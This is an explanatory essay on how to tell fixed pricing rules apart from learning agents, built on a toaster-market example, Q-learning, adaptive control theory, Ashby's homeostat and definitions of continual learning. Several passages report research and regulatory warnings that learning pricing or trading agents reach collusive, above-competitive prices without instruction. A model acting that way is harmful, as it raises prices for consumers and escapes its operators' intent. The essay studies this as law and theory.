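# Where the line falls between fixed-rule automation and learning agents

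## Rules, states, parameters and learning: the terms of the dispute

Much commercial software decides things like what to charge for a toaster, when to sell a share or which driver to send to a passenger, without a person approving each decision. Some of this software follows a procedure that a programmer wrote in full beforehand. Other programs, usually sold as artificial intelligence (AI), change their own procedure based on how earlier decisions turned out. Several researchers and regulators now argue that when these learning programs adjust to one another, they create a danger that older automation did not.

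*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest claim, that AI systems adapting to one another pose risks distinct from those of single agents or less advanced technologies. Its list of risk sources includes the feedback loops and unpredictability that this mutual adaptation can produce. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (2026) says that modern AI agents are adaptive, unlike earlier rule-based agents, and that new risks appear as they multiply. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) adds that when agents learn from each other, both the individual agents and their interactions are opaque. An article on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025), goes further and describes today's agents as rewriting themselves as they go, unlike regular software. That description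 is imprecise, since most large language models keep the same internal settings from one release to the next.

Regulators have also raised this concern. In November 2026, Singapore's competition authority warned that AI systems could learn to coordinate prices with competitors (Xinhua, *Singapore watchdog flags AI risks to competition, consumers*, 2026). The same month, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said that autonomous trading agents might collude and amplify market swings (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

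The claim compares programs that learn with programs that merely follow rules, so anyone who wants to test it or write a law about it has to say which programs belong in each group. This distinction matters more because the simple programs may not be harmless. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reported findings that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices.

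### Two sellers and five programs

Two online sellers offer the same toaster, which costs each of them 4. Each uses a repricing program that sets its price 1 below the rival's last price, but never below 5. If one seller opens at 10, the other posts 9, the first drops to 8, and so on until both reach 5 and stay there. Programs like this are common. *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and Simple Rule-Based Pricing* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) describes commercial repricers that undercut competitors by a fixed amount or percentage and stop at a minimum the seller chooses. One of them can reprice a product every two minutes.

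The program's *policy* is the mapping from what it has observed to what it does next. Here, the policy is to take the rival's last price and subtract 1, but go no lower than 5. A *parameter* is a stored quantity that sets how a system responds to its inputs, and that people treat as constant or slowly changing. This program's parameters are the step of 1 and the floor of 5. The *state* is everything the system carries from one step to the next that affects its later behaviour, and this program carries almost nothing. A *fixed rule* is a policy whose parameters the running program does not change, so this program follows a fixed rule even though its price falls repeatedly during the price war. A *learner*, in ordinary use, is a system that changes its own parameters in response to experience.

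Now vary the program on one side of the market.

- (a) The bare rule, exactly as above.
- (b) The rule with a memory. One version puts the price back to 10 every midnight; another undercuts the average of the rival's last three prices instead of the latest one. This is a *stateful heuristic*, a hand-written rule that keeps some memory but has no designed learning step.
- (c) A policy that a developer trained against simulated rivals and then froze. The program runs a neural network with *frozen weights*, meaning that the network's parameters stay constant while it is in use.
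- (d) A program that updates its own estimates of what each price is worth after every sale.
- (e) The bare rule again, except that an analyst looks at the rival each week and changes the floor. A person changing the settings of a deployed rule is *retuning* it. *Retraining* is the equivalent for a program like (c): someone fits the model again on newer data, on a schedule or by decision.

| Variant | What changes | Who or what changes it | How often | On what evidence |
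|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Bare rule | The price only | The program | Whenever the rival's price moves | The rival's last price |
| (b) Rule with memory | The price, and a timer or an average | The program | Nightly, or at each new price | The clock, or the rival's recent prices |
| (c) Trained, then frozen | The price; the weights only before launch | The program sets prices; the developer's training run set the weights | Prices constantly; weights never after launch | The rival's prices; before launch, simulated sales |
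| (d) Updates its estimates | The price and the value estimates | The program | After every sale | The profit on its own sales, and the rival's reply |
| (e) Retuned rule | The price and the floor | The program sets prices; the analyst sets the floor | Prices constantly; the floor weekly | The rival's last price; the analyst's reading of the rival |

### How the program in (d) learns

Variant (d) uses *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes these methods as gradually building up information about the best action in each situation. *Q-learning* is the simplest well-known method in the family and the one economists most often use in simulated markets.

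A Q-learning program keeps a table. Each row is a situation, here the rival's last price, and each column is a price the program might charge. (Computer scientists call the row a "state", a narrower use of the word than the one above.) Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit that will follow, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each sale the program nudges one cell towards what it has just seen:

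new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + δ × best estimate in the next row)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the estimate. The discount factor δ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much future profit counts relative to profit today.

Suppose the rival's last price was 8 and the program charges 7. It sells one toaster and makes a profit of 3. The cell for "rival at 8, charge 7" held 20. The rival replies with 6, and the best cell in the row for 6 holds 18. With δ at 0.9, the new estimate is 3 + 0.9 × 18 = 19.2, and with α at 0.1 the cell moves from 20 to 19.92. The program makes this update without being told anything about demand or the rival's code. After enough updates, the highest cell in each row marks the price that looks best based on the program's experience.

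A program that always chose the highest cell would never test whether an untried price earns more, so it sometimes picks a price at random. In their simulations, Wang and colleagues gave each of two sellers ten possible prices and a table with one row for every pair of last prices. Each table has only 100 rows and 10 columns but can encode 10 to the power of 100 different policies. They reduced the chance of a random choice towards zero and stopped updating the tables once the best price in every row had stayed the same for at least 1,000 periods. From then on the program only looked up prices, which changed it from a case of (d) to a case of (c).

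Whether the estimates ever settle depends partly on the rival. If the rival runs the bare rule, it always answers a price of 7 with 6, so the learning program can treat it as part of the environment. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes this point about any opponent with a fixed policy. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) says that single-agent methods suffice against opponents that do not learn. But if the rival is also a case of (d), its reply to 7 may be 6 this week and 9 next month, and each program's estimates go out of date as the other changes its behavior. Hammond and colleagues note that a single Q-learning agent will reach the best policy under modest conditions, while several of them together can cycle.

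This also affects a seller whose own program learns nothing. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change just because other agents have updated their policies, even if its own stays fixed.

It is harder to say how large the effect is in practice. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, two Q-learning sellers took roughly 350,000 rounds to settle, compared with 40,000 when one of them used an undercutting rule instead. But the researchers also made random exploration fade almost seven times faster in the second case, which could account for most of the gap.

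*Co-adaptation* occurs when two or more systems each change how they respond because of how the others behave. A fixed pricing rule that drops from 8 to 7 because its rival went from 9 to 8 is not co-adapting, since its price changes but the way it responds does not. Two sellers who both revise their rules for Christmas are not co-adapting either, because they are responding to the season and not to each other. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, draw the same distinction between changes that a deployed policy provokes in others and changes with outside causes.

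### Three variants that resist sorting

Nearly everyone would call (a) a fixed rule and (d), while it is still updating, a learner. The trouble lies with the rest.

The version of (b) that averages three prices charges 9 after its rival has charged 10 three times in a row. If the rival then drops to 7 and stays there, the program charges 8, then 7, then 6. Its response to the same price changes only because of the prices it has seen before. Most programmers would say that it has learned nothing, because the formula stays the same. But if the program used a running average instead, with each new average equal to 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the latest price, its arithmetic would have the same form as the Q-learning update. It would still lack any measure of how profitable each price has been. Even that difference narrows in commercial products. Amazon offers sellers a tool, which Wang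 and colleagues class as rule-based, that cuts the price automatically when sales fall below a threshold, so it responds to the seller's own results, much as (d) does.

Variant (c) raises a different difficulty because it did learn but has since stopped. If training happened to produce a network that undercuts by 1 down to 5, its prices would always match the bare rule's, and nobody watching the market could tell the two apart. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed products, call this pattern of training a system and then fixing its behavior "train-then-fix". They count AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, among its examples. The fixing is rarely permanent, though, because people retrain the system when they notice that its performance has decayed.

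One objection is that periodic retraining is itself a way of learning. Behdin and colleagues partly accept this. They say retraining can count as learning when the agent triggers it, but that people outside the agent usually make that decision. Their own main example, Cursor Tab, is hard to classify. It suggests code to programmers, and each cycle of releasing a version, collecting new data and releasing the next takes one and a half to two hours. The tool may therefore look fixed over ten minutes even though it adapts over a day.

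A frozen network can take a long record of recent prices as input, and its outputs can change as the record fills up, even though its weights stay the same. Language models work this way, and researchers treat them differently from Q-learners. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) describes an experiment on investors deciding whether to pull out of a fund. Q-learning agents revised their strategies over many simulated rounds according to what paid off, while language-model agents read a description of the situation and reasoned about it. The European Central Bank likewise notes that language models do not learn from realised pay-offs through repeated trial and error.

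On any given Tuesday, the code of (e) is the same as that of variant (a), but over a year its floor follows the rival, and changes in the floor alter where both sellers' prices settle. The floor is a parameter, and it changes because of experience with the rival. By the ordinary definition, (e) falls short of being a learner only because the program does not change its *own* parameter. Writers on the subject do not always keep this distinction. Hammond and colleagues define adaptive agents by their learning algorithms, but they also expect that "AI agents or their designers" will keep adapting to other agents, a phrase that covers both (d) and (e).

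### Four views of where the line falls

On one view, a system learns if its running program contains a step that changes its own policy. This is close to how Hammond and colleagues separate adaptive agents from agents whose strategies and network weights stay fixed. By that test, only (d) of the five systems learns.

Another view is that no formal line exists, because a learner can be described as a fixed rule if everything that learning changes is counted as part of an enlarged, or *augmented*, state. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a related idea. It treats every agent as searching through a chosen set of basic behaviours, so whether an agent is still learning depends on which set is chosen.

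One can also treat the difference as one of degree, with systems varying in how much of their response can change with experience and how quickly. The variants then lie along a scale, with (a) near one end and (d) near the other.

In the last view, what adapts is the *loop*, meaning the deployed software together with the people, data and procedures that change it. Trivedi and colleagues, for instance, include people, institutions and other algorithms among the things that adjust to a deployed system. By this definition, (d) and (e) both adapt, and so does (c) once somebody retrains it on new sales data.

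## The view that learning is a property of the algorithm

The strongest form of the view that learning happens inside the algorithm is that a system is a learner if the running program uses feedback on its own results to change the quantities that determine how it responds. The running program must make the change, so an analyst resetting the toaster seller's floor every week does not count, nor does a developer training a network and then freezing it. The change must also come from the program's own results, which rules out settings that follow the clock or the weather.

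Engineers had this idea long before anyone sold pricing software. In control engineering, which deals with devices such as autopilots and thermostats that hold a machine to a target, Drenick and Shahbender proposed in 1957 that an adaptive system monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters in the direction of better performance. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, note the implication that a non-adaptive system keeps its parameters fixed. They also describe an early method from 1958, the MIT rule. An ordinary feedback controller steers the machine, and a second loop around it adjusts one of the controller's settings, θ:

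rate of change of θ = −k × e × (how much e changes when θ changes)

Here e is the gap between the machine's actual output and the output of a reference model, and k sets the speed of adjustment. If e is positive and raising θ would widen it, the rule lowers θ. The inner loop controls the machine, and the outer loop adjusts the inner loop based on how well the inner loop has performed. Proponents of the view hold that the outer loop is what makes the system a learner.

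### Why draw the line there

When the bare rule charges 7 against a rival's 8, it gives the response its programmer chose. The programmer of a Q-learning seller chose the list of prices, the learning rate and the reward, but the seller learned its response to 8 from its sales. Harrington (2018) builds a legal argument on such a story in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*. A manager unhappy with her profit margin installs software that is "not a pricing rule but rather a learning algorithm", because it tries different pricing rules to find the most profitable one. She does not understand how it works and plans to review it after a year. Her only competitor has installed something similar, and neither manager knows about the other's purchase. Profits dip at first, but then prices climb and settle above the competitive level. Both managers are pleased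 with the result and keep the software.

Harrington assumed that programs could do this, and in 2018 considered it an open question how easily they would do it in real markets. Fisher (2025) reports that in later empirical work, both Q-learning programs and pricing agents built on language models consistently reached supra-competitive prices without being instructed to and without communicating about prices.

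The year between installation and review matters to the argument. A tester who gives the bare rule every rival price from 5 to 10 gets a complete record of what it will do, and the record stays accurate until somebody edits the code. The same test on a Q-learning program shows only what the program would do at the time of the test. After several thousand more sales, the best cell in the row for 8 may be 9 instead of 7, although nobody has edited the code. If the rival's program is learning too, the two can change a lot in response to each other before anyone looks again.

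A court can read a learner's update formula, but the learner's future prices depend on sales that have not happened yet, so the court would have to test the learner repeatedly or test the formula itself. This limits Sethi's (2026) argument in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that pricing algorithms make a firm's strategy observable through technical or economic tests because they follow predictable computational rules. It also limits Harrington's similar suggestion that courts could read the code, or feed it data and watch the prices.

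It is also harder to attribute intent to anyone. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that the maker or operator of a learning machine cannot in principle predict its future behaviour, and so cannot be morally responsible or liable for it. This is probably too strong, because a manager who deploys a program with profit as its only goal has still made a decision that others can criticise.

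Fixed rules can also produce surprises. If one seller's rule is "rival plus 2" and the other's is "rival minus 1", the price goes up by 1 every round for as long as both programs run, though neither programmer may have wanted that. The argument from choice therefore has to be about responses rather than outcomes, because with fixed rules somebody chose each response, even if nobody foresaw their combined effect.

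### Two versions from competition law

The best-known legal version comes from Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, who wrote about tacit collusion, where rivals keep prices high by reacting to one another without any agreement, which is generally legal. Their *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* (2015) sets out four scenarios. Two of them, in which people use computers to run a cartel or many firms share one pricing algorithm, fit existing law fairly well, but the other two are disputed.

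In Ezrachi and Stucke's "predictable agent" scenario, each firm designs its own software to react to the market in a given way, for instance by following a rival's price rise and punishing a cut, knowing that its rivals are likely to do the same. In their "autonomous machine" scenario, which they later call the "digital eye" in *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, the firm sets only a target such as maximum profit and forbids illegal acts such as price fixing. The software finds its own means by experiment. Neither scenario involves an agreement. With a predictable agent, prosecutors can still look for evidence of the firm's motives, and the firm may be liable under American law on unfair practices or European law on the abuse of a dominant position. For the autonomous machine, Ezrachi and Stucke list no evidence of intent and describe liability as unclear.

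Ezrachi and Stucke's distinction depends more on what the designers foresaw than on how the program works. They imagine firms calibrating a predictable agent on historical data, and accept that a firm using a self-learning program might be liable if very strong evidence showed that the firm wanted to manipulate the market. Their example is Athena Capital Research, a trading firm that the US Securities and Exchange Commission sanctioned in 2014. Athena's staff had named their algorithm Gravy and written in emails about "owning the game". Someone could run a learning program intending to manipulate the market, or write a fixed rule without that intent, so how a program works is at best a rough guide to intent.

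Huffman and Schmidt-Kessen (2022), in *Algorithmic Pricing*, distinguish algorithms by how they work, using a split they call deliberately simplistic. An "if-then" algorithm carries out a command, such as undercutting a known group of competitors by a set discount. A machine-learning algorithm also records the results, such as sales and profit, and adjusts its later decisions accordingly. They think it reasonable to attribute an if-then program's prices to the person who gave the command, because the results are highly predictable and others can reverse-engineer them. The case for attribution is weaker with machine learning, because the results are less predictable and harder to reverse-engineer.

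Their article also reports a finding that is at odds with the fear that learning programs will drift into collusion. In the experiments they review, collusion was less likely when the decision process was more opaque, apparently because understanding how the other side decides helps in coordinating. If this holds generally, whether a program follows if-then rules or learns determines how easy its prices are to attribute, but not whether it is harmful.

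Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, uses the same terms but draws the line differently, between rules that a seller defines and strategies that an algorithm develops for itself. The Q-learning programs in his experiments had stopped learning before they played against people, but he counts them as self-learnt because they had developed their own strategies. Werner also cites a survey of third-party repricing tools in which 27% were said to use self-learning algorithms, but this figure doesn't show how many keep updating after a seller installs them.

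This difference matters because the reasons for the view do not all support the same line. Nobody chose the individual responses of a trained and frozen network, and its intent is as hard to find as that of a program that is still learning. But a test of the frozen network at release stays valid, at least if the network keeps no long record of past events, and two such networks cannot drift together between inspections. Someone worried about blame therefore has reason to follow Werner and look at a policy's origin, while the feedback criterion suits someone worried about monitoring.

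### Looking up a setting and finding out whether it worked

Control engineers faced a similar ambiguity in the 1960s. *Adaptive Control Theory* (Gaines, 1969) addressed it by describing an adaptive controller as having two levels, a lower one that carries out a policy and an upper one that selects it. In *open-loop* adaptation, the upper level identifies the current conditions and picks the policy that goes with them. In *closed-loop* adaptation, it measures how well its present and past policies have performed and uses that to pick the next.

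A toaster program that uses a floor of 5 when stock is high and 6 when stock is low adapts in the open-loop sense. If the seller's table of floors is wrong, the program will keep using it. A program that tries a floor of 5 for a week, then 6 for a week, and keeps whichever earned more adapts in the closed-loop sense. Only the second program is a learner by the feedback criterion. Gaines thought the two kinds of adaptation were most powerful together, because looking up a setting is fast when the change is expected and feedback can catch errors in the table.

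He also proposed telling them apart by reversing the sign of the input. A simple servo, a device that drives an error towards zero, then pushes the error the wrong way and oscillates, whereas a person tracking a moving target reverses their hand movements within half a second.

The same test works on sellers. Suppose buyers start to see a low price as a sign of a counterfeit, so that more toasters sell at 9 than at 7. The bare rule keeps undercutting. The Q-learning program earns less at 7, so its estimate for 7 falls, while occasional random trials raise its estimate for 9. Eventually it charges 9.

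### Hard cases

*Gain scheduling* is common in aircraft. Engineers set in advance how strongly the controller should react at each speed and altitude, and the controller looks up the right setting in flight. Its parameters change constantly, so a definition based only on changing parameters would count it as a learner. The feedback criterion does not count it as one, because the settings depend on measured conditions. GlobalSpec's *Gain Scheduling* describes the controller as fixed during operation, with no learning capability to correct an inaccurate schedule. Lecture slides from LTH, the engineering faculty of Lund University, also list gain scheduling separately from adaptation.

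The nightly price reset is just as clear, since only the clock causes it, but an outside observer would mistake it for learning. Gaines wrote that an adaptive system is characterised by a changing response to the same situation. A program that responds to a rival's price of 7 with 6 at 11:59 pm and with 10 at midnight seems to fit that description. The observer would have to find the clock inside the program, or watch for several nights, to see what causes the change.

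The moving average stores the rival's prices, which are partly reactions to the program's own prices, so in a loose sense it stores its own results. But it does not score them, and would average them in the same way if every sale lost money. The criterion therefore classifies it correctly as long as "results" means results scored against a goal.

On this view, an automatic A/B tester counts as a learner. It shows half the visitors a price of 9 and the other half 10, moves everybody to the more profitable price after a thousand visits, and then tries another pair. A beginner could write it in an afternoon with ordinary if-then statements, but it moves among pricing rules in search of profit, as Harrington's account requires. Some people will find it odd that this program counts while a large neural network with frozen weights does not, but the criterion doesn't depend on sophistication, which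 is arguably a strength.

The *integral term* of a thermostat-style controller is a hard case for the criterion. Suppose the target is 20 degrees and the heater gets 100 watts for every degree of shortfall, plus a stored amount (the integral term) that grows each minute by 10 watts per degree of shortfall. At 18 degrees the heater starts at 200 watts. If the room stays at 18 degrees for ten minutes, the stored amount reaches 200 watts and the heater gets 400. The response to the same temperature has doubled because the earlier heating did not warm the room.

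Most engineers would call this ordinary feedback. But Annaswamy and Fradkov give a general form for the parameter adjustments of later adaptive controllers:

rate of change of θ = −k × e × φ

where φ is a signal that the designer chooses. If φ is simply 1 and k stays constant, θ changes in proportion to the error, which is exactly what the stored amount does. One could rename it "estimated heat loss" and present the thermostat as a device that learns about its room.

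Gaines's sign reversal would exclude the thermostat, but it could also exclude the MIT rule, one of the founding examples of adaptive control. If someone wires the controller to a cooler by mistake, the stored amount grows and the room gets colder, so the integral term fails the test. The MIT rule can fail too because the designer has to supply its last factor, including the sign, from a model of the machine, and reversed controls would make the rule adjust θ the wrong way. One could instead separate the stored amount from θ by how quickly each changes, as the control engineer Karl Johan Åström did, but that makes the difference one of degree.

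Amazon's tool that cuts a seller's price when sales fall below a threshold is fixed-rule automation, like the thermostat. It reacts to the seller's own results, but in the market where buyers distrust cheap toasters, it would keep cutting the price as sales fell.

### Whether "parameter" is only a name

The thermostat example leads to a more general objection. A computer's memory holds numbers, and a programmer decides which to call parameters and which to call state. If learning means changing the parameters, whether a program learns seems to depend on these labels.

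Some computer scientists ran into this problem when they tried to define adaptation, and conceded much of the point. Bruni, Corradini and colleagues (2015), in *A White Box Perspective on Behavioural Adaptation*, observe that the usual definition, software that modifies its behaviour in response to changes in its environment, covers almost any program. They propose defining adaptation as any change, while the program runs, to "control data" chosen by the designer. But they accept that the designer could in principle choose no variables or all of them. Their example is a robot that joins up with others if a hill is too steep and otherwise proceeds alone. Whether the robot adapts when it meets a steep hill depends on whether the steepness flag is part of the control data.

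They consider this progress because it moves the decision from the observer to the designer. That is sensible for a team organising its own code, but in a competition case it would let the firm under investigation decide whether it had used a learner. A seller could call its Q-table "market memory" and declare no control data.

A defender of the view can reply that the feedback criterion never depended on the labels. One could give two copies of a pricing program the same rival prices at the same times, but send one of them false profit figures for a month, and then show both a rival price of 8. Two copies of the bare rule, the moving average or the nightly reset will respond identically, while two Q-learning programs or two A/B testers may well respond differently. Renaming the table cannot change that outcome, because it depends on whether there is a causal route from profit to later responses.

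This reply refutes the claim that the distinction is only a matter of naming, but it does not produce a sharp line everywhere, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a result. Gaines described adaptation as a relation among a controller, the system it controls and a purpose, and the purpose comes from the designer or the observer. For a thermostat, the temperature error is both the input it responds to and the only measure of how well it is doing, so nobody can falsify one without falsifying the other.

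Most pricing software takes the rival's price as its input and the seller's profit as its score, so the two signals are separate. The criterion therefore works better on the toaster market than on the devices engineers first devised it for. It becomes uncertain again when a program sets its price from the seller's own sales, as Amazon's tool does.

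## The argument that every learner is a fixed rule over a larger state space

The test with false profit figures distinguishes a Q-learning program from the bare rule, whatever the numbers in memory are called. But someone can accept that result and still deny that the Q-learning program ever changes its rule. On this account, its two copies follow the same rule and respond differently to a price of 8 because they are in different states. Any learning program can be redescribed this way in a few lines.

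### Moving the parameters into the state

Let s be what the program remembers about the market, such as the rival's last price, and let θ be the parameters that learning changes. In each round a learner picks an action and then updates its parameters:

a = π(s, θ)

θ′ = U(θ, experience)

The policy π picks the price a. The update U turns the old parameters into new ones, θ′, using what happened in the round: the situation, the price charged, the profit and the rival's reply. Now treat the pair z = (s, θ) as the state. The program then looks like this:

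a = Π(z)

z′ = F(z, profit, rival's reply)

Π and F are the old π and U with some bookkeeping for s. The programmer wrote them before launch, and they don't change while the program runs. Everything that learning changes is now part of the augmented state z, so the program meets the ordinary definition of a fixed rule.

Suppose a seller has only two prices, low and high. Its program keeps one profit estimate for each price, charges the price with the higher estimate, and then moves that estimate halfway towards the profit it earned (a step size of 0.5). The estimates start at 5 for low and 6 for high. The program charges the high price and earns 2, so the estimate for high becomes 6 + 0.5 × (2 − 6) = 4. Next time it charges the low price, because that estimate is now higher.

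| Round | Estimates before (low, high) | Price charged | Profit | Estimates after (low, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 6) | High | 2 | (5, 4) |
| 2 | (5, 4) | Low | 1 | (3, 4) |
| 3 | (3, 4) | High | 6 | (3, 5) |

Someone who sees the pair of estimates can predict every price in the table with one fixed instruction. From the prices alone, the program might seem to have learned to avoid the high price and then stopped avoiding it.

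The same argument covers more complicated learners if z is larger. If a program explores at random less often over time, the state must also include a count of the rounds and the number from which the computer generates its "random" choices. If the program tunes its own learning rate, the state must include α too. Even a program that rewrites its own code fits, because the code is also stored in memory and the processor's instruction set stays fixed.

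### Ashby on machines that reorganise themselves

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby developed this argument in the 1940s with brains in mind. *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (Ashby, 1947) argued that a machine could be determinate, with each state fixing the next, and still reorganise itself spontaneously, which was commonly believed to be impossible. Ashby thought there was good evidence that the nervous system did both.

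In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) used the term step-functions for variables that hold still for a while and then jump. He described a system of three variables, A, B and S, in which each state determines the next. S keeps one value until A and B reach certain critical combinations, then jumps to another. An observer who records only A and B will see them follow one pattern on some days and a different pattern on others, for no visible reason. An observer who also records S will see a single pattern. Ashby argued that the people who called living things determinate and the people who called them capable of spontaneous change could therefore both be right, if they were talking about different lists of variables.

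He also built a machine to test the idea, the homeostat. It had four units, each with a magnet on a pivot, and each unit sent a current that pushed on the other units' magnets. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch in its unit moved to the next of 25 positions, which changed how that unit responded to the others. Ashby had taken the settings at those positions from a table of random numbers. The four switches had 390,625 possible combinations, and they kept moving until they reached one that held the magnets steady. Someone watching only the magnets would have seen the machine try different behaviours and keep one that worked. But eight variables, the four magnet angles and the four switch positions, were enough to determine everything it did.

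Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, generalised this into a claim that no machine changes its own organisation, by which he meant the rule that takes its present state to its next one. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* summarises his argument for two ways the rule might change. If the rule depends on the machine's current state, the real rule is the larger one that includes this dependence, and that rule does not change. If the rule depends on some outside input, the machine is not reorganising *itself*, and counting the source of the input as part of the machine gives a single unchanging rule again. In a passage quoted by Berrisford (2017) in *More on self-organisation varieties*, Ashby did allow that a machine can appear to organise itself when it is coupled to a second machine. This supports the view that the whole loop is what adapts.

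The argument is valid, but moving θ into the state does not show that Q-learning programs don't really learn. If it did, it would show the same about animals, because the argument applies to them too. One of Ashby's main examples was a kitten that first blunders towards a fire and later settles at a comfortable distance. He never doubted that the kitten had learned, and he used the larger state to explain how a mechanism could learn.

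Ashby also kept the distinction between a variable and a parameter. He wrote that the importance of telling a change in one from a change in the other "can hardly be over-estimated". In a clock, for example, the minute hand's position is a variable, and the regulator that makes the clock run fast or slow is a parameter. He accepted that a quantity can be counted as either for as long as it stays constant. The observer chooses which variables to list, but will make bad predictions if the list leaves out a quantity that changes.

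### Beliefs and strategies

Statisticians routinely use the augmented state in the Bayesian bandit problem. Suppose the toaster seller, whose cost is 4, can offer each visitor a price of 6 or 9, and each visitor either buys or leaves. The seller does not know how likely a visitor is to buy at either price. If it starts out treating every likelihood as equally plausible, everything it has learned fits into four counts, the sales and refusals at each price, and its estimate of the chance of a sale at each price is (sales + 1) ÷ (offers + 2).

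Suppose the seller has had 7 sales and 1 refusal at a price of 6, and 1 sale and 3 refusals at a price of 9. The expected profit is 0.8 × 2 = 1.60 at the low price and about 0.33 × 5 = 1.67 at the high one, so a seller who considers only the next sale offers 9. If the visitor refuses, the expected profit at the high price drops to 1.43, and the seller offers the next visitor 6. A more patient seller would also value what it could learn from an offer. It can find the best plan by working backwards from the last visitor, after whom there are no more sales to learn for.

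The result is a table that lists the price to offer for every possible set of counts. For 100 visitors it has about 4.4 million entries, and the seller can compute all of them before the first visitor arrives. By the feedback criterion this seller is a learner, since its sales alter its later prices, but it also looks up each price in a finished table. That weakens the argument that nobody chose a learner's individual responses, because the seller could read each of them in advance. However, the table depends on the chance of a sale at each price staying the same. If a rival is changing its prices in response, the old counts mislead the seller, and a table that allowed for every way the rival might behave would be far larger.

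Game theorists reach the same conclusion through their definition of a strategy. In a repeated game, a *strategy* is a complete plan that gives an action for every possible history of play. "Charge 9 until the rival undercuts, then charge 5 forever" is a strategy, and so is Q-learning with a given learning rate, discount factor, exploration scheme and starting table. Each seller picks a strategy before the first round and keeps it for the whole game, even if that strategy is Q-learning and its estimates change during play.

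With two Q-learning sellers, the joint state consists of both Q-tables and the last prices, and one fixed map updates it each round. If co-adaptation requires each seller to change its whole strategy, two learning programs can never co-adapt. Hardly anyone worried about learning agents would accept that conclusion.

Learning against a rival that also learns is still hard in practice under the new description. Each seller sees the other's prices but not the other's table, like Ashby's observer, who records A and B but not S. The changing environment of single-agent theory becomes a fixed environment with a large hidden part, but the seller's estimates go out of date just as fast. A rival with only one hidden bit of memory, like the strategy that charges 5 forever after being undercut, would cause the same kind of trouble on a much smaller scale.

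### Fixed rules as learners

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, by David Abel and five colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines an agent as a function that takes a history, the full sequence of what the agent has done and observed, and gives a probability for every possible action. Abel and his colleagues accept that this leaves no real distinction between an agent and a policy. Q-learning and undercutting by 1 are both functions of this kind.

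They reintroduce learning by comparing an agent with a chosen set of other agents, which they call a *basis*. A *learning rule* selects one member of the basis after each history. If the agent always acts exactly as the selected member would, one can describe the agent as if it were searching through the basis. Their Theorem 3.1 shows that every agent in every environment can be described this way, using any of infinitely many bases that don't contain the agent itself.

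To prove this, one can number all the histories that can occur and build two programs. The first copies the agent on even-numbered histories and does something different on odd-numbered ones, and the second does the opposite. Neither program is the original agent, but switching between them reproduces its behaviour. Three programs that each copy the agent on a different third of the histories give another basis, and so on without end.

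These bases are contrived, but a more natural one makes the same point about the toaster market. It consists of six programs, one for each price from 5 to 10, and each program always charges its own price. When the rival drops from 9 to 8, the bare rule switches from the program that charges 8 to the one that charges 7. Described this way, a price war is a search through six programs, and it ends when the seller settles on the one that charges 5.

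Abel and colleagues call an agent a *continual learner* relative to a basis if it can be described as searching through the basis and there is no possible history in which it settles on a member. Under this definition, a program with a clock can count as a continual learner while a famous learning algorithm does not. The bare rule settles at 5 against a copy of itself, so it is not a continual learner relative to the six constant prices. With the nightly reset, it returns to 10 every midnight and never settles, so it is one. The Q-learning sellers that Wang and colleagues simulated are not continual learners relative to the set of fixed price tables, which seems the natural basis for them, because each seller eventually settled on one table.

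Choosing a different basis reverses the verdicts. Suppose the members are "charge what the rival charges", "charge 1 less", "charge 1 more" and so on. Undercutting by 1 is now a single member, so the bare rule never has to switch except at its floor. But a program that always charges 9 must switch members whenever the rival's price moves, so it counts as "learning" for as long as that price keeps changing.

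Abel and colleagues prove a result of this kind in Theorem 4.1, which concerns problems instead of programs. They call a problem one of continual reinforcement learning, again relative to a basis, if all the best agents for it are continual learners. The theorem shows that a different basis can remove that status. One simply adds the best agents to the basis, after which they have settled from the start. (This works as long as some available agent is neither one of the best nor already in the basis.)

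Abel and colleagues also prove that, even with the basis specified, no general procedure can determine whether any given agent in any given environment ever settles. They imagine an environment that displays the successive steps of a computer program. The agent outputs "not yet" until the program halts and "halted" from then on, and the basis contains only an agent that always outputs "halted". The first agent settles on the second exactly when the program halts, so a procedure that could always determine whether agents settle could also determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible. By a similar argument, no procedure can always determine whether a basis can reproduce a given set of agents.

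### Whether dependence on a basis makes the definition empty

Abel and colleagues acknowledge the obvious objection that if the verdict depends on an arbitrary choice, the definition may be empty. They first reply with a conjecture that any definition of continual learning that uses ideas like "learning" and "convergence" will rest on some arbitrary reference object. Their second reply, which they consider more important, is that the choice is heavily constrained in practice. An engineer who builds a neural network has chosen an architecture that the available computing power can support, and the possible settings of its weights form the obvious basis. The obvious learning rule is the engineer's chosen training method, such as gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step in the direction that most improves performance.

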